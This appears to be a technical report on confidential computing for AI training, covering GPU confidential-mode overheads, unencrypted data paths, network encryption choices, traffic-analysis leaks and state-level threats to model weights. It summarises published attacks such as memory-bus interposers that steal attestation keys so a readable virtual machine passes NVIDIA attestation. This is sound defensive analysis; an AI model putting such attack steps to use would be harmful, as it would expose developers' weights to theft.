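A poorly suited loading program can move data more slowly than any of these transfer rates. Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model in confidential mode in 287 seconds using vLLM's default loader, or 0.22 GB/s. At that rate, 1 TB would take about an hour and a quarter. They cut the time to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight contexts in advance and copying through all of them at once. Both loads ran in confidential mode, so the difference reflects better software and doesn't measure the slowdown from encryption.

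### Commands to the GPU

Verma and Drean found that confidential mode slows kernel launches, the commands that start programs on the GPU. On a B300, issuing one launch took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, or 3.5 times as long. Launching a kernel and waiting for its result took 55 microseconds instead of 14, or 3.9 times as long. On Hopper, the two operations took about 2.0 and 2.6 times as long.

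The overhead also depends on how many GPUs the virtual machine has. Verma and Drean found about twice as much overhead with several GPUs as with one on Blackwell, but no such jump on Hopper. Asad and Grunseid saw a similar difference on B200s. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to a launch with one GPU, and a launch with eight GPUs took about 31 microseconds.

Encrypting the command itself is probably a small part of this delay. According to Verma and Drean, most of the extra time goes into preparation before the encryption. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted channel between the driver and the GPU System Processor. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Gu and colleagues point out, most of the components are closed.

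A program can avoid most of the launches by using CUDA graphs, which let it record a fixed sequence of kernels once and then start the whole sequence with a single command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 launches. Without a graph, the step took 2.6 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.4 in confidential mode. With the whole step in one graph, it took 2.5 milliseconds in normal mode and 2.6 in confidential mode.

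They also propose a simple formula in which confidential mode adds 12 microseconds per launch. It fits their vLLM test well, but it predicts 2.2 extra milliseconds for the test program without a graph, and they measured 3.7. The formula is useful as a rough lower estimate.

Real programs rarely fit a whole step into one graph. The version of vLLM that Asad and Grunseid tested split its graph at every attention layer, so it still issued about 185 commands per step. Training can use graphs too, but only for the parts of a step that repeat the same operations on data of the same shape.

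### Transfers between GPUs

The clearest evidence about NVLink encryption comes from Verma and Drean's comparison of Blackwell, which encrypts NVLink, with Hopper, which doesn't. In confidential mode, large transfers kept 89 percent of their normal bandwidth on Blackwell and 94 percent on Hopper. Since Hopper lost 6 percent without encrypting the link, NVLink encryption probably accounts for only about half of Blackwell's 11 percent loss, assuming confidential mode's other overheads are similar on both generations.

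The loss also depends on how a program sends the data. Asad and Grunseid found that B200s lost 11 to 12 percent of their bandwidth when the copy engines moved the data and 18 percent when the GPU's compute units did. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in confidential mode, well below NVLink 5's nominal 900 GB/s. They didn't repeat the test with the mode off, so encryption may not be the cause of the gap.

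A fixed delay slows small messages instead. In Verma and Drean's tests, every exchange between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper. NVLink encryption can't explain the delay on Hopper, and the similar figure on Blackwell suggests it explains little of the delay there. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to the work NVIDIA's firmware does to set up each operation. Asad and Grunseid measured a similar delay on B200s, where a short write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

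Suppose a 60-layer model runs with tensor parallelism and needs two exchanges per layer, or 120 for each token. At 12.5 microseconds each, the extra delay is

120 × 12.5 µs = 1,500 µs = 1.5 ms

If the server normally takes 5 milliseconds per token, the extra 1.5 milliseconds increases that time by 30 percent. If it normally takes 20 milliseconds, the increase is 7.5 percent. When the server generates tokens for 128 requests in the same step, the 1.5 milliseconds is spread across 128 tokens, adding about 12 microseconds per token.

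This fixed delay matters far less for training with large batches. Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit training step took 1.85 seconds longer in confidential mode. The delay would account for that only if it occurred about 148,000 extra times, at 12.5 microseconds each. Lower bandwidth and lost features are more likely causes in that test.

### What encryption would cost without special hardware

One academic study reports slowdowns that would rule out confidential training. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained six models with ordinary data parallelism for *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. On four GPUs, each training step took 8.7 times as long on average with encryption, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. On eight GPUs, each step took 16 times as long on average.

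These results come from an emulation. NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers that supported several GPUs in one CVM, so the researchers wrote AES-GCM programs and ran them on the GPUs' compute units. They checked the emulation against a single real H100 in confidential mode. Training times for the language models differed by 1.3 percent on average, and those for two image models by 13 and 16 percent. Because the check used only one GPU, it didn't test the traffic between GPUs that caused the large slowdowns.

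No NVIDIA product encrypts NVLink traffic this way, so the results only estimate the throughput a GPU would lose if it had to encrypt in software. The losses of 10 to 19 percent that Asad and Grunseid report are a much better guide for training on Blackwell.

The study still shows that encryption slows training less when GPUs send gradients in fewer, larger messages. In each training step, GPT-2-XL started 142 all-reduces, each covering part of its gradients. On four GPUs, every all-reduce requires each GPU to do 12 encryption or authentication operations, so each GPU did 1,704 per step. The researchers cut the slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6 times to 3.0 times by collecting gradients into larger groups before sending them.

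Lee and colleagues also emulated full sharding with GPT-2-XL on two GPUs, which took only 21 percent longer with encryption. The likely reason is that it needed only five communication operations per step instead of 142. They attribute the small slowdown to each exchange covering only part of the model, but full sharding normally sends more data in total than ordinary data parallelism.

### Reducing the loss

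The most effective ways to reduce encryption's overhead give the GPU more arithmetic per message and command. In ordinary data parallelism, the gradients stay the same size when each GPU processes more training examples per step, so with a larger batch the GPUs send less gradient data per example. Developers can't increase the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size the model learns less from each additional example. They can also combine gradients into larger groups to send fewer messages, though this leaves less opportunity to communicate and compute at the same time.

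Splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces the number of exchanges. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 with tensor parallelism over four and over eight GPUs. With one request, the model kept 59 percent of its normal throughput on four GPUs and 46 percent on eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73 and 68 percent. A very large model may not fit in the memory of fewer GPUs, but developers can use pipeline parallelism, which needs fewer exchanges, for part of the split.

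Keeping weights and optimizer state in HBM avoids the slow link to the CPU. CUDA graphs reduce the number of commands, and a worker thread keeps slow copies from blocking the main program. None of these measures restores multicast on Blackwell.

Measuring the improvement is harder in confidential mode, which disables many of the GPU's timing and profiling tools. SGLang normally runs brief speed tests to choose the fastest version of a routine, but in confidential mode those tests can return nonsense, including negative times. NVIDIA's modifications use a different clock on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid also advise restarting the system between tests. One of their early runs showed a 16 percent loss for a job that actually lost 2 percent, because a previous program had left the GPU in a bad state. Verma and Drean ran each training test only once per mode, so their tests are worth repeating.

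### Training across many servers

No study published by August 2026 appears to have measured the pretraining of a large model across several servers in confidential mode. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data, and developers use thousands of GPUs for it. Verma and Drean, Asad and Grunseid, and Yin and Wang all tested single servers. Lee and colleagues tested no more than eight GPUs, but they expect encryption on the processor to become the main bottleneck with larger numbers.

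The single-server results probably understate the loss, because without GPUDirect RDMA, data for another server has to pass through a bounce buffer at each end. Each GPU in the earlier trillion-parameter example needs 2 TB for a forward pass, which a network card could deliver in 20 seconds. Just copying that data from the receiving processor to its GPU takes almost three minutes at the 11.3 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured for one context, or about one minute at the 34.2 GB/s they reached with several processes.

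Combining methods reduces the data each GPU must receive. If each GPU needs only 1/128 of the model, it receives 15.6 GB in the forward pass, which takes 0.16 seconds at the network card's full speed and 1.4 seconds at 11.3 GB/s. In a long training step, much of that transfer might happen while the GPU is doing arithmetic. A 72-GPU rack would also keep more of the traffic on NVLink.

Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore the direct path once both the GPU and the network card support it. Until then, a developer who plans a large confidential run should first test on at least two servers with the same model split and batch size.

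## Where does plaintext still cross a board or a cable?

Weights still cross the board as plaintext in Hopper servers when confidential mode is on, because Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink. In every generation, weights can also cross the network between servers as plaintext, because NVIDIA's confidential modes don't extend beyond the server or rack. Operators have to encrypt that traffic themselves, and the method they choose determines which devices can read the data.

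### Path by path

The table describes eight-GPU servers with Intel or AMD processors. "Undocumented" means that NVIDIA's public documents don't make clear whether a link is encrypted. The entry for NVLink on Blackwell relies on NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which covers the B200 and B300. The Vera Rubin entries marked "encrypted" are NVIDIA's claims, and nobody appears to have tested them publicly.

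| Path | Hopper server | Blackwell server | Vera Rubin rack | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage to host | Plaintext unless the owner encrypts the files | Plaintext unless the owner encrypts the files | Encrypted, for local drives that support PCIe IDE | NVIDIA, undated; NVIDIA, January 2026 |
| Host memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Undocumented | Verma and Drean, June 2026 |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted payload, readable headers | Encrypted payload, readable headers | Encrypted | NVIDIA, August 2025; Verma and Drean, June 2026; NVIDIA, January 2026 |
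| GPU to HBM | Plaintext, inside the package | Plaintext, inside the package | Undocumented | Verma and Drean, June 2026 |
| GPU to GPU | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted | NVIDIA, August 2025; NVIDIA, mid-2026; NVIDIA, January 2026 |
| GPU to switch | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted on the cable, undocumented inside the switch | Verma and Drean, June 2026; NVIDIA, January 2026 |
| CPU to CPU | Undocumented | Undocumented | Encrypted | NVIDIA, January 2026 |
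| GPU to network card | Encrypted as far as the CVM, then plaintext unless software encrypts it | Encrypted as far as the CVM, then plaintext unless software encrypts it | Encrypted by PCIe IDE, software support undocumented | NVIDIA, August 2025; NVIDIA, November 2025; NVIDIA, January 2026 |
| Server to server | Plaintext unless the operator encrypts it | Plaintext unless the operator encrypts it | Plaintext between racks unless the operator encrypts it | NVIDIA, undated, for the limits of the rack |

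HBM traffic stays inside the GPU package, and NVIDIA encrypts the RTX PRO 6000's traffic to its external memory.

In a server with two processors, data also crosses between the sockets whenever a GPU attached to one processor accesses memory attached to the other. Intel or AMD determines whether that link is encrypted, so a buyer has to ask the processor maker as well as NVIDIA.

The last two rows matter most for large training runs. NVIDIA describes a planned Japanese installation with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera processors, the same two-to-one ratio as in the 72-GPU rack. If the installation is built from those racks, it will have about 382. Each rack could be a single security domain, but a training run across all of them would still send data over the ordinary network between racks.

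### Why the network card can't read GPU memory

GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) normally makes this network fast. The sending server's network card reads a weight shard from a GPU's HBM over PCIe and sends it to the receiving server's card, which writes it directly into another GPU's HBM.

In confidential mode, the GPU blocks direct reads of its memory by the network card, because the card is outside the trust boundary and would receive plaintext. In its August 2025 notes, NVIDIA separated features that it might enable later from those that are "incompatible" with confidential computing, and put GPUDirect RDMA in the second group. NVIDIA still listed the feature as unsupported in its November 2025 operations guide, explaining that memory handles can't pass beyond the trust boundary. GPUDirect RDMA depends on giving the network card that kind of access.

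The feature's status on newer systems is less clear. NVIDIA's January 2026 description of Vera Rubin includes IDE and TDISP, the two mechanisms that could bring a network card inside the boundary, but Blackwell's hardware support for TDISP didn't mean customers could use it. Confidential Bare Metal removes the hypervisor because the tenant runs the host. The GPU would still have to allow the network card to access its protected memory, and NVIDIA doesn't address this in its overview of the mode.

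### The detour through the processor

Without GPUDirect RDMA, a weight shard travels from a GPU in one server to a GPU in another as follows:

1. The first GPU's copy engine encrypts the shard and writes it to the bounce buffer.
2. The driver in the CVM decrypts it into private memory.
3. Software in the CVM encrypts it again, with a network key, and writes it to a second shared buffer.
4. The network card reads that buffer and sends the ciphertext.
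5. The receiving server performs the same steps in reverse.

The third step exposes plaintext weights if the training software doesn't encrypt its messages. The card can read only shared memory, so the CVM puts the weights in a buffer that the hypervisor can also read. The dishonest administrator can then read them without an interposer or access to the cables. PyTorch, the library that many developers use for training, has distributed-training functions that send messages unencrypted, according to its security policy. Turning on confidential mode doesn't encrypt these messages, so an operator has to add encryption underneath PyTorch, for example with an IPsec tunnel that ends inside each CVM.

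The detour also limits speed, even if encryption takes no time. A B300 connects to its host over PCIe 5.0 at 64 GB/s each way, while its 800-gigabit network card can send 100 GB/s. Data that passes through the host can therefore use at most 64 percent of the card's bandwidth.

The processors would struggle to reach even that. Each byte needs one decryption and one encryption in each server. For eight GPUs sending and receiving 64 GB/s each, the processors have to handle

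8 × 64 GB/s × 2 directions × 2 operations = 2,048 GB/s

At the 13.9 GB/s per core that Asad and Grunseid measured, this takes 147 cores, which would leave 21 for other work on the 168-core server that Gu and colleagues examined. In practice, the driver becomes the bottleneck much earlier. Yin and Wang's 11.3 GB/s for one CUDA context would use about a ninth of the network card's bandwidth. Using several contexts helps, but NVIDIA says the GPU's supply of secure copy channels limits how many can run at once.

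### What would restore the direct path

With TDISP, a CVM could check the network card, admit it and let it exchange data with the GPU over an IDE-encrypted link. On a DGX B300 the cards connect directly to the GPUs, so this traffic never reaches the processor's port. The encrypted stream would have to run between the card and the GPU, and the GPU would have to verify that the card serves the same CVM. This is harder than the usual arrangement, in which every stream has the processor at one end.

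The network card would also have to be inside the trust boundary and covered by attestation, because it would decrypt data arriving over PCIe before sending it. For Blackwell, NVIDIA describes an evidence bundle that combines the GPU's report with measurements from the processor, but none from a network card. For Vera Rubin, it lists network cards among the parts that customers can verify.

Another design would keep the card outside the trust boundary. The sending GPU could encrypt each message with a key shared only with the receiving GPU, so the cards, the switches and both hosts would handle ciphertext. This is plausible because Hopper's copy engines already contain AES hardware. But NVIDIA hasn't announced such a feature, and a training job's keys would have to be managed across thousands of GPUs.

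### Four ways to encrypt the scale-out network

MACsec encrypts one Ethernet cable at a time, and the port at each end holds the key. Every switch decrypts each frame, chooses the next cable and encrypts the frame again, so a message is plaintext inside every switch it passes through. MACsec protects well against someone who taps a cable but does nothing against a compromised switch. The same is true of link IDE on PCIe.

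IPsec encrypts traffic between two endpoints, and ordinary switches forward the packets without the key. The endpoints can be CVMs, which encrypt in software, or network cards, which encrypt in hardware. Each pair of endpoints needs its own keys and a record of the packets already received, to reject replays. In a cluster with thousands of GPUs, a network card may have too many connections to hold all these keys and records in memory.

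Google designed PSP to reduce that burden and published it in 2022. The receiving card keeps a master key. When a packet arrives, the card derives the connection's key from the master key and a number in the packet header, so it doesn't have to store a key for every incoming connection. The sender gets its copy of the key in advance over a channel that is already encrypted between the two ends.

Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI and supercomputing networks, reached version 1.0 in June 2025. Its optional transport security sublayer also encrypts traffic between endpoints. It borrows from IPsec and PSP, and lets a group of endpoints, called a secure domain, derive their keys from shared key material. Sharing key material suits a training job, in which all the GPUs belong to one developer, but one compromised endpoint could endanger the whole domain.

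| Method | Where plaintext appears | What a cable tap still sees | Published speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Both network cards and every switch | Frame sizes, timing and the addresses of the ports | 12.8 Tb/s for a whole Spectrum-4 switch |
| IPsec in the CVM | Only inside the two CVMs | Packet sizes, timing and endpoint addresses | Depends on processor cores |
| IPsec in the network card | The cards and the path from each card to its GPU or host | Packet sizes, timing and endpoint addresses | BlueField-4 is an 800 Gb/s card, with no separate encryption rate |
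| PSP in the network card | The cards and the path from each card to its GPU or host | As for IPsec, plus a connection number | BlueField-4 is an 800 Gb/s card, with no separate encryption rate |
| Ultra Ethernet security | The endpoints, usually network cards | Packet sizes, timing and endpoint addresses | Depends on the product |

For a developer who distrusts the cloud company, IPsec inside the CVM is the safest of these options today, but also the slowest. The faster options all need plaintext in the network card. Until TDISP protects the path to the card, that plaintext has to pass through shared host memory, so hardware encryption in the card would stop a cable tap but leave the weights exposed to the hypervisor.

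None of the four is a native InfiniBand protocol. NVIDIA sells Vera Rubin racks with either Ethernet or InfiniBand connecting them. IPsec can protect ordinary IP traffic carried over InfiniBand, but not the RDMA traffic that customers usually buy InfiniBand for. A security-conscious developer might choose between the two networks for this reason alone.

### Does BlueField-4 encrypt at 800 Gb/s?

NVIDIA's BlueField page calls BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor, an "800 Gb/s infrastructure platform." The reseller PNY advertises 800 Gb/s performance and, separately, AES-GCM acceleration for IPsec, TLS and PSP, the same protocols that NVIDIA (2026) lists in a June datasheet. The 800 Gb/s figure describes how much traffic the card can handle, and none of the three sources gives a rate with encryption turned on.

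Encryption at full speed is plausible, since by the earlier estimate a card that carries 100 GB/s each way needs only four AES engines per direction. A buyer should still ask for a speed measurement with the intended protocol and packet size, and with traffic in both directions at once.

In a product brief for its older Spectrum-4 switch, NVIDIA lists 12.8 Tb/s of line-rate encryption. That is enough for 16 ports at 800 Gb/s, but the switch's total capacity is 51.2 Tb/s. If NVIDIA counts both figures the same way, an operator can encrypt only a quarter of the switch's traffic at full speed.

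In a Vera Rubin rack, ConnectX-9 cards carry more of the training traffic than BlueField-4 does. NVIDIA distinguishes the front-end network, which connects users and applications to the cluster, from the back-end network, which connects the GPUs. ConnectX-9 cards serve the back-end network, and BlueField-4 configures and monitors them. So the speed at which GPUs in different racks can exchange encrypted weights depends on the ConnectX-9, and a developer can't infer it from an encryption rate for BlueField-4, even a measured one.

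NVIDIA designed this arrangement so that the cloud company's software on BlueField-4 controls the ConnectX-9 cards and the tenant's operating system can't interfere. This protects the cloud company and its other customers from a hostile tenant, but confidential computing has to protect the tenant from the cloud company. If the same software also chose the encryption keys, the cloud company could decrypt anything it recorded from the cables. The keys should come from the tenant, over a channel that the BlueField-4 can't read, and a developer should ask for this explicitly.

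### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Even with perfect encryption, an eavesdropper on the network can see which servers exchange data, how much they send and when. Training makes these patterns unusually clear because it repeats the same operations in every step.

Suppose a model with one trillion parameters has 100 equal layers, and 1,024 GPUs train it with full sharding alone. Each GPU receives almost 20 GB before each layer, so someone watching the traffic through its network card would see about 100 bursts in the forward pass. Assuming two bytes per parameter, they could infer 100 layers of 10 billion parameters each. Real software often fetches the next layer while it computes the current one, which makes the gaps between bursts harder to see, but the observer could still estimate the model's size from the total traffic per step.

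The time per step reveals more. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the eavesdropper sees a step every 60 seconds and guesses that each GPU does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, they get

1,024 × 10¹⁵ × 60 / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 10 million tokens per step

Counting the steps then gives the size of the training run. Pauses show when the run failed, and a burst of traffic to storage shows when the developer saved a checkpoint, which would help a thief decide when to act.

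Other ways of splitting the model leak less precise information. With tensor parallelism, message size depends on the number of tokens times the layer's width. An all-reduce of 268 MB could mean 8,192 tokens and a width of 16,384, or twice as many tokens and half the width. The addresses still show which GPUs form a group, and so how the developer divided the model.

Researchers have inferred the structure of much smaller models from similar clues. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks*, studied an accelerator that encrypts its external memory, but where an attacker can still see the address and timing of each access. Because one layer's output is the next layer's input, the pattern of writes and later reads showed where each layer began and ended. From this, the researchers could narrow the model down to a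 small set of possible structures.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020) did something similar on an NVIDIA GPU in *DeepSniffer*. They trained a program to recognize a model's sequence of layers from timing and the volume of memory traffic. They then built substitute models with the same structure and used them to craft inputs that fool the original. Knowing the structure raised the success rate from 14.6–25.5 percent to 75.9 percent. Both studies concern image-recognition models and memory traffic inside one machine. Neither tested a training cluster's network, where the messages are larger and the eavesdropper sees less detail about each operation.

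The clearest evidence from network packets comes from *Whisper Leak* (2025), in which McDonald and Bar Or recorded encrypted responses streamed to users from 28 language models. A classifier could usually tell from packet sizes and timing alone whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, though it couldn't read the text.

### Why structure is much less than weights

A thief with the weights can run the model immediately, but a competitor who knows only its structure still has to train it with the same data and computing power. Many developers publish their models' structures anyway.

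In most training, the size of each message depends on the model's shape and the batch, so two models with the same structure and entirely different weights produce the same sequence of sizes. An eavesdropper could therefore record these sizes for months without learning any of the trillion-parameter model's 16 trillion bits of weights.

Encryption doesn't hide the size or destination of a message, so either can leak information if it depends on the numbers in the message. Hua, Zhang and Suh studied an accelerator that could skip zeros to save bandwidth, so the amount of data it wrote depended on the results of its arithmetic. By choosing inputs and watching that amount, they could work out the ratios between weights and biases. Compressing gradients to a variable length could create a similar leak, although an attacker on the network could rarely choose the inputs. Expert parallelism also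 leaks a little, because the amount of data each GPU receives depends on which experts the model selects.

An operator can hide these differences by padding every message to a fixed size. Fixed-length compression and ordinary uncompressed gradients don't need padding. Hiding the overall rhythm of training would take constant dummy traffic, which uses bandwidth the GPUs need, so most developers would probably accept that an eavesdropper can estimate the model's size.

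## How far does link encryption protect weights from a state-level attacker?

Link encryption stops an attacker from reading weights off a wire, but a state can also get them by reading host memory, recruiting an employee, tampering with firmware or altering a chip before delivery. NVIDIA's confidential modes partly protect against some of these methods and don't protect against others.

### What the manufacturers promise

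According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's confidential computing should protect a CVM's code and data from the host and from interposers on PCIe or on DDR memory (the standard type of host memory). In confidential mode, the BMC can still check the GPU card's health but can't reach a customer's data, and JTAG, a connection engineers use to debug chips, is disabled.

NVIDIA promises protection against memory interposers, but it doesn't design the memory encryption this depends on. In an eight-GPU server, Intel or AMD designs that encryption, and neither company promises that it will withstand an interposer. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and Intel (2025) takes the same position on its own processors.

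Gu and colleagues cite opening the GPU's package and probing the wires between the die and the HBM as a clear example of the "sophisticated physical attacks" that NVIDIA excludes. They call this attack highly impractical, and its impracticality is the reason the GPU protects its HBM with access controls rather than encryption. A state laboratory might find the attack more practical than a criminal would.

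### What the highest security level requires

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, defines the five security levels usually used to rate defenses against state-level attackers. A system at security level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, the kind those groups can run more than 100 times a year. A system reaches SL5 if its owner could plausibly claim that it stops most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

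Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with the note "when available", and SL5 includes everything from the lower levels. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production. But it is only one of many requirements at SL5, which also include a completely isolated network for storing weights, formal verification of key hardware, very strict limits on who may supply hardware, and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4.

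RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. They explicitly require link encryption, naming NVLink and UALink as examples. The table compares their main requirements for accelerators with what NVIDIA offers.

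| Requirement in the draft | NVIDIA's GPUs |
|---|---|
| Encrypt all traffic between accelerators and detect changes to it | Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but NVIDIA doesn't explain how it detects changes. Hopper leaves NVLink in plaintext. |
| Accelerators authenticate each other without relying on the host | Undocumented |
| The accelerator alone decides which of its memory the host can reach | Blackwell depends on the CPU's protections for this |
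| The accelerator runs only signed code, including the programs that do the model's arithmetic | The GPU checks its own firmware, but Blackwell depends on the CPU's protections for other code |
| Data stays encrypted until it is inside the accelerator | Software in the CVM decrypts the weights, and the driver encrypts them again for the GPU |
| Resist or detect tampering wherever data is plaintext | NVIDIA's promise excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

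Blackwell meets much of the first requirement, and most of the others concern the ends of the link. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers have to build such features into a chip before they finish its design, so a laboratory must ask for them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. Their timetable roughly matches the 2024 report, which warned that such measures could take five years, according to SecurityWeek. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

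### The memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that used an interposer between the processor and its memory modules. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on older DDR4 memory. Weeks later, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use. The table includes SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

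| Attack | Memory | Protection defeated | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP | About $50 | Read and altered protected memory on Intel, and got around attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Recovered an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Recovered attestation keys and other cryptographic keys |

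According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, all three attacks exploit the processors' use of deterministic encryption, in which the same data always gives the same ciphertext under the same key. An eavesdropper can therefore tell when a value repeats and gradually match ciphertexts to known values. AES-GCM on a link doesn't have this weakness, because the IV changes with every message. Doing the same for memory is harder, since the processor would have to store a counter for every block and look it up on each access.

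The weakness can expose weights as well as keys. In 2024, a research attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

TEE.fail affects the processors that buyers would choose today. It tested a fifth-generation Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 processor, and Intel's notice covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, which is designed for TDX Connect. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack worked on fully updated machines in trusted status. It also worked with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding switched on, because that feature stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's ciphertext but doesn't stop an interposer from reading it from the wires.

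### How a stolen key defeats a sound GPU

The researchers used the stolen keys to run AI programs outside any protected environment while still passing attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA's design requires evidence from both the processor and the GPU, and an attacker with a processor's attestation key can forge the processor's evidence. An ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can read, then passes for a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The GPU's evidence can be genuine, so the attacker doesn't have to break the GPU or its links.

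If a laboratory's key broker accepts this evidence and releases the decryption key for a model's weights, the false CVM decrypts the weights in memory that the attacker can read, before they reach the PCIe link. The attacker also controls the driver, which holds the session keys for the GPU's copy engines, so encrypting the PCIe traffic with AES-GCM does not protect the weights from the attacker.

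The attacker may not need access to the laboratory's servers. They could buy a server of the same type, extract its key at leisure and use that key to vouch for a machine elsewhere. A verifier can block this by accepting only machines on a list. Intel suggests a similar measure, in which platform owners use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control, and therefore who is guarding them. A laboratory that owns its servers can easily keep such a list, but a cloud customer has to get it from the provider.

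The manufacturers have offered few other remedies. AMD said in October 2025 that it didn't plan any mitigation. Intel recommends an integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, which make the processor use the wrong memory location. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with P-cores. It detects altered data, so it probably does little against an interposer that only reads.

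These results weaken a main selling point of confidential computing. VentureBeat wrote that Vera Rubin lets customers verify a cloud provider cryptographically instead of relying on a contract. But the verification depends on keys inside the provider's building, and if someone there can extract them for under $1,000, the customer still has to rely on the contract and the provider's physical security. NVIDIA makes the Vera processor itself, so buyers should ask NVIDIA, rather than Intel or AMD, whether its memory encryption is deterministic.

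### The administrator and the technician

Confidential mode protects best against a malicious host administrator who has only remote access. But this protection depends on the processor's isolation having no flaws, and researchers keep finding some. The timeline on Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on SEV-SNP's integrity, and two attacks on TDX from 2024. A state probably knows of unpublished flaws. RAND cites an estimate that half of such flaws stay undetected by outsiders for at least five years after an attacker first finds them.

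Link encryption prevents a technician with a bus tap from reading the weights, except on Hopper's NVLink, which is unencrypted. A state might store the ciphertext until it has a quantum computer to decrypt it, but by then the model would probably be obsolete.

However, a technician who can reach a GPU board can usually reach the memory modules in the same server. TEE.fail needs physical access, as SecurityWeek notes, and so does any bus tap, but a memory interposer built from cheap second-hand parts looks far easier than a custom tap on a 900 GB/s link. Encrypting NVLink therefore blocks only the harder route for a technician working with a compromised administrator.

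### An insider with access to the CVM

Link encryption does not protect weights from an employee who can run programs inside the CVM, where the weights are already decrypted. The draft SL5 standard relies on other controls against this threat. It requires two people to approve sensitive operations on weights. The computers that hold weights run only tested, signed code, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave these computers, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed the attempt.

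Thiergart and colleagues don't set the limit, but it is easy to estimate for the earlier trillion-parameter model. To make 2 TB take a full year, the outgoing rate would have to be

2 × 10¹² bytes / 31.5 million seconds ≈ 63 KB/s

At four bytes per token, that limit allows about 16,000 tokens of output per second. This is enough for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot, which may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A thief could also compress the weights, so a cautious laboratory would set the limit lower.

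Even a perfect limit wouldn't stop an employee from explaining how the laboratory trains its models. A later RAND report describes this knowledge as much harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories.

### Compromised firmware and signing keys

Firmware on the GPU manages the link keys, so malicious firmware could copy the weights after decryption or leak the keys. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can load new firmware onto the card, so the protection of the weights depends on secure boot and attestation.

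An attacker who stole NVIDIA's signing key could get malicious firmware past secure boot. Attestation might still detect it, because its measurements wouldn't match the values NVIDIA publishes. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to corrupt those values or find a flaw early enough in the boot process to falsify the measurements. A state that had already broken into NVIDIA might be able to both steal the key and defeat attestation. Exploiting an unknown flaw in genuine firmware would be simpler, since the signature and measurements would be correct.

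Code signing has failed in other systems. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, their lowest-level updatable code. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on machines that used SEV-SNP.

The draft standard also covers attacks that need no malicious firmware. A hostile host might run several approved GPU programs in an order that moves weights somewhere the host can read them, even if each program is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. Firmware could check that programs run in an approved sequence, as in the research design Ascend-CC, or developers could merge the programs into larger ones and verify that those don't leak weights.

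### A supply-chain implant

How well encryption protects against an implant depends on where the attacker puts it. An extra chip on the circuit board that taps PCIe or NVLink gets only ciphertext if the link is encrypted. An implant next to the memory modules could do what TEE.fail's interposer does. An implant inside the GPU could read plaintext, and attestation wouldn't expose it if the altered chip still held a genuine key. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a hardware backdoor added during manufacturing can bypass every other protection.

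They recommend X-ray inspection, electrical testing and checks on a sample of accelerators before acceptance. For the network between buildings, they also require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a backdoor in one doesn't expose the data. A laboratory can't combine two suppliers' devices this way for NVLink, because NVIDIA builds the encryption into the same chip that handles the plaintext.

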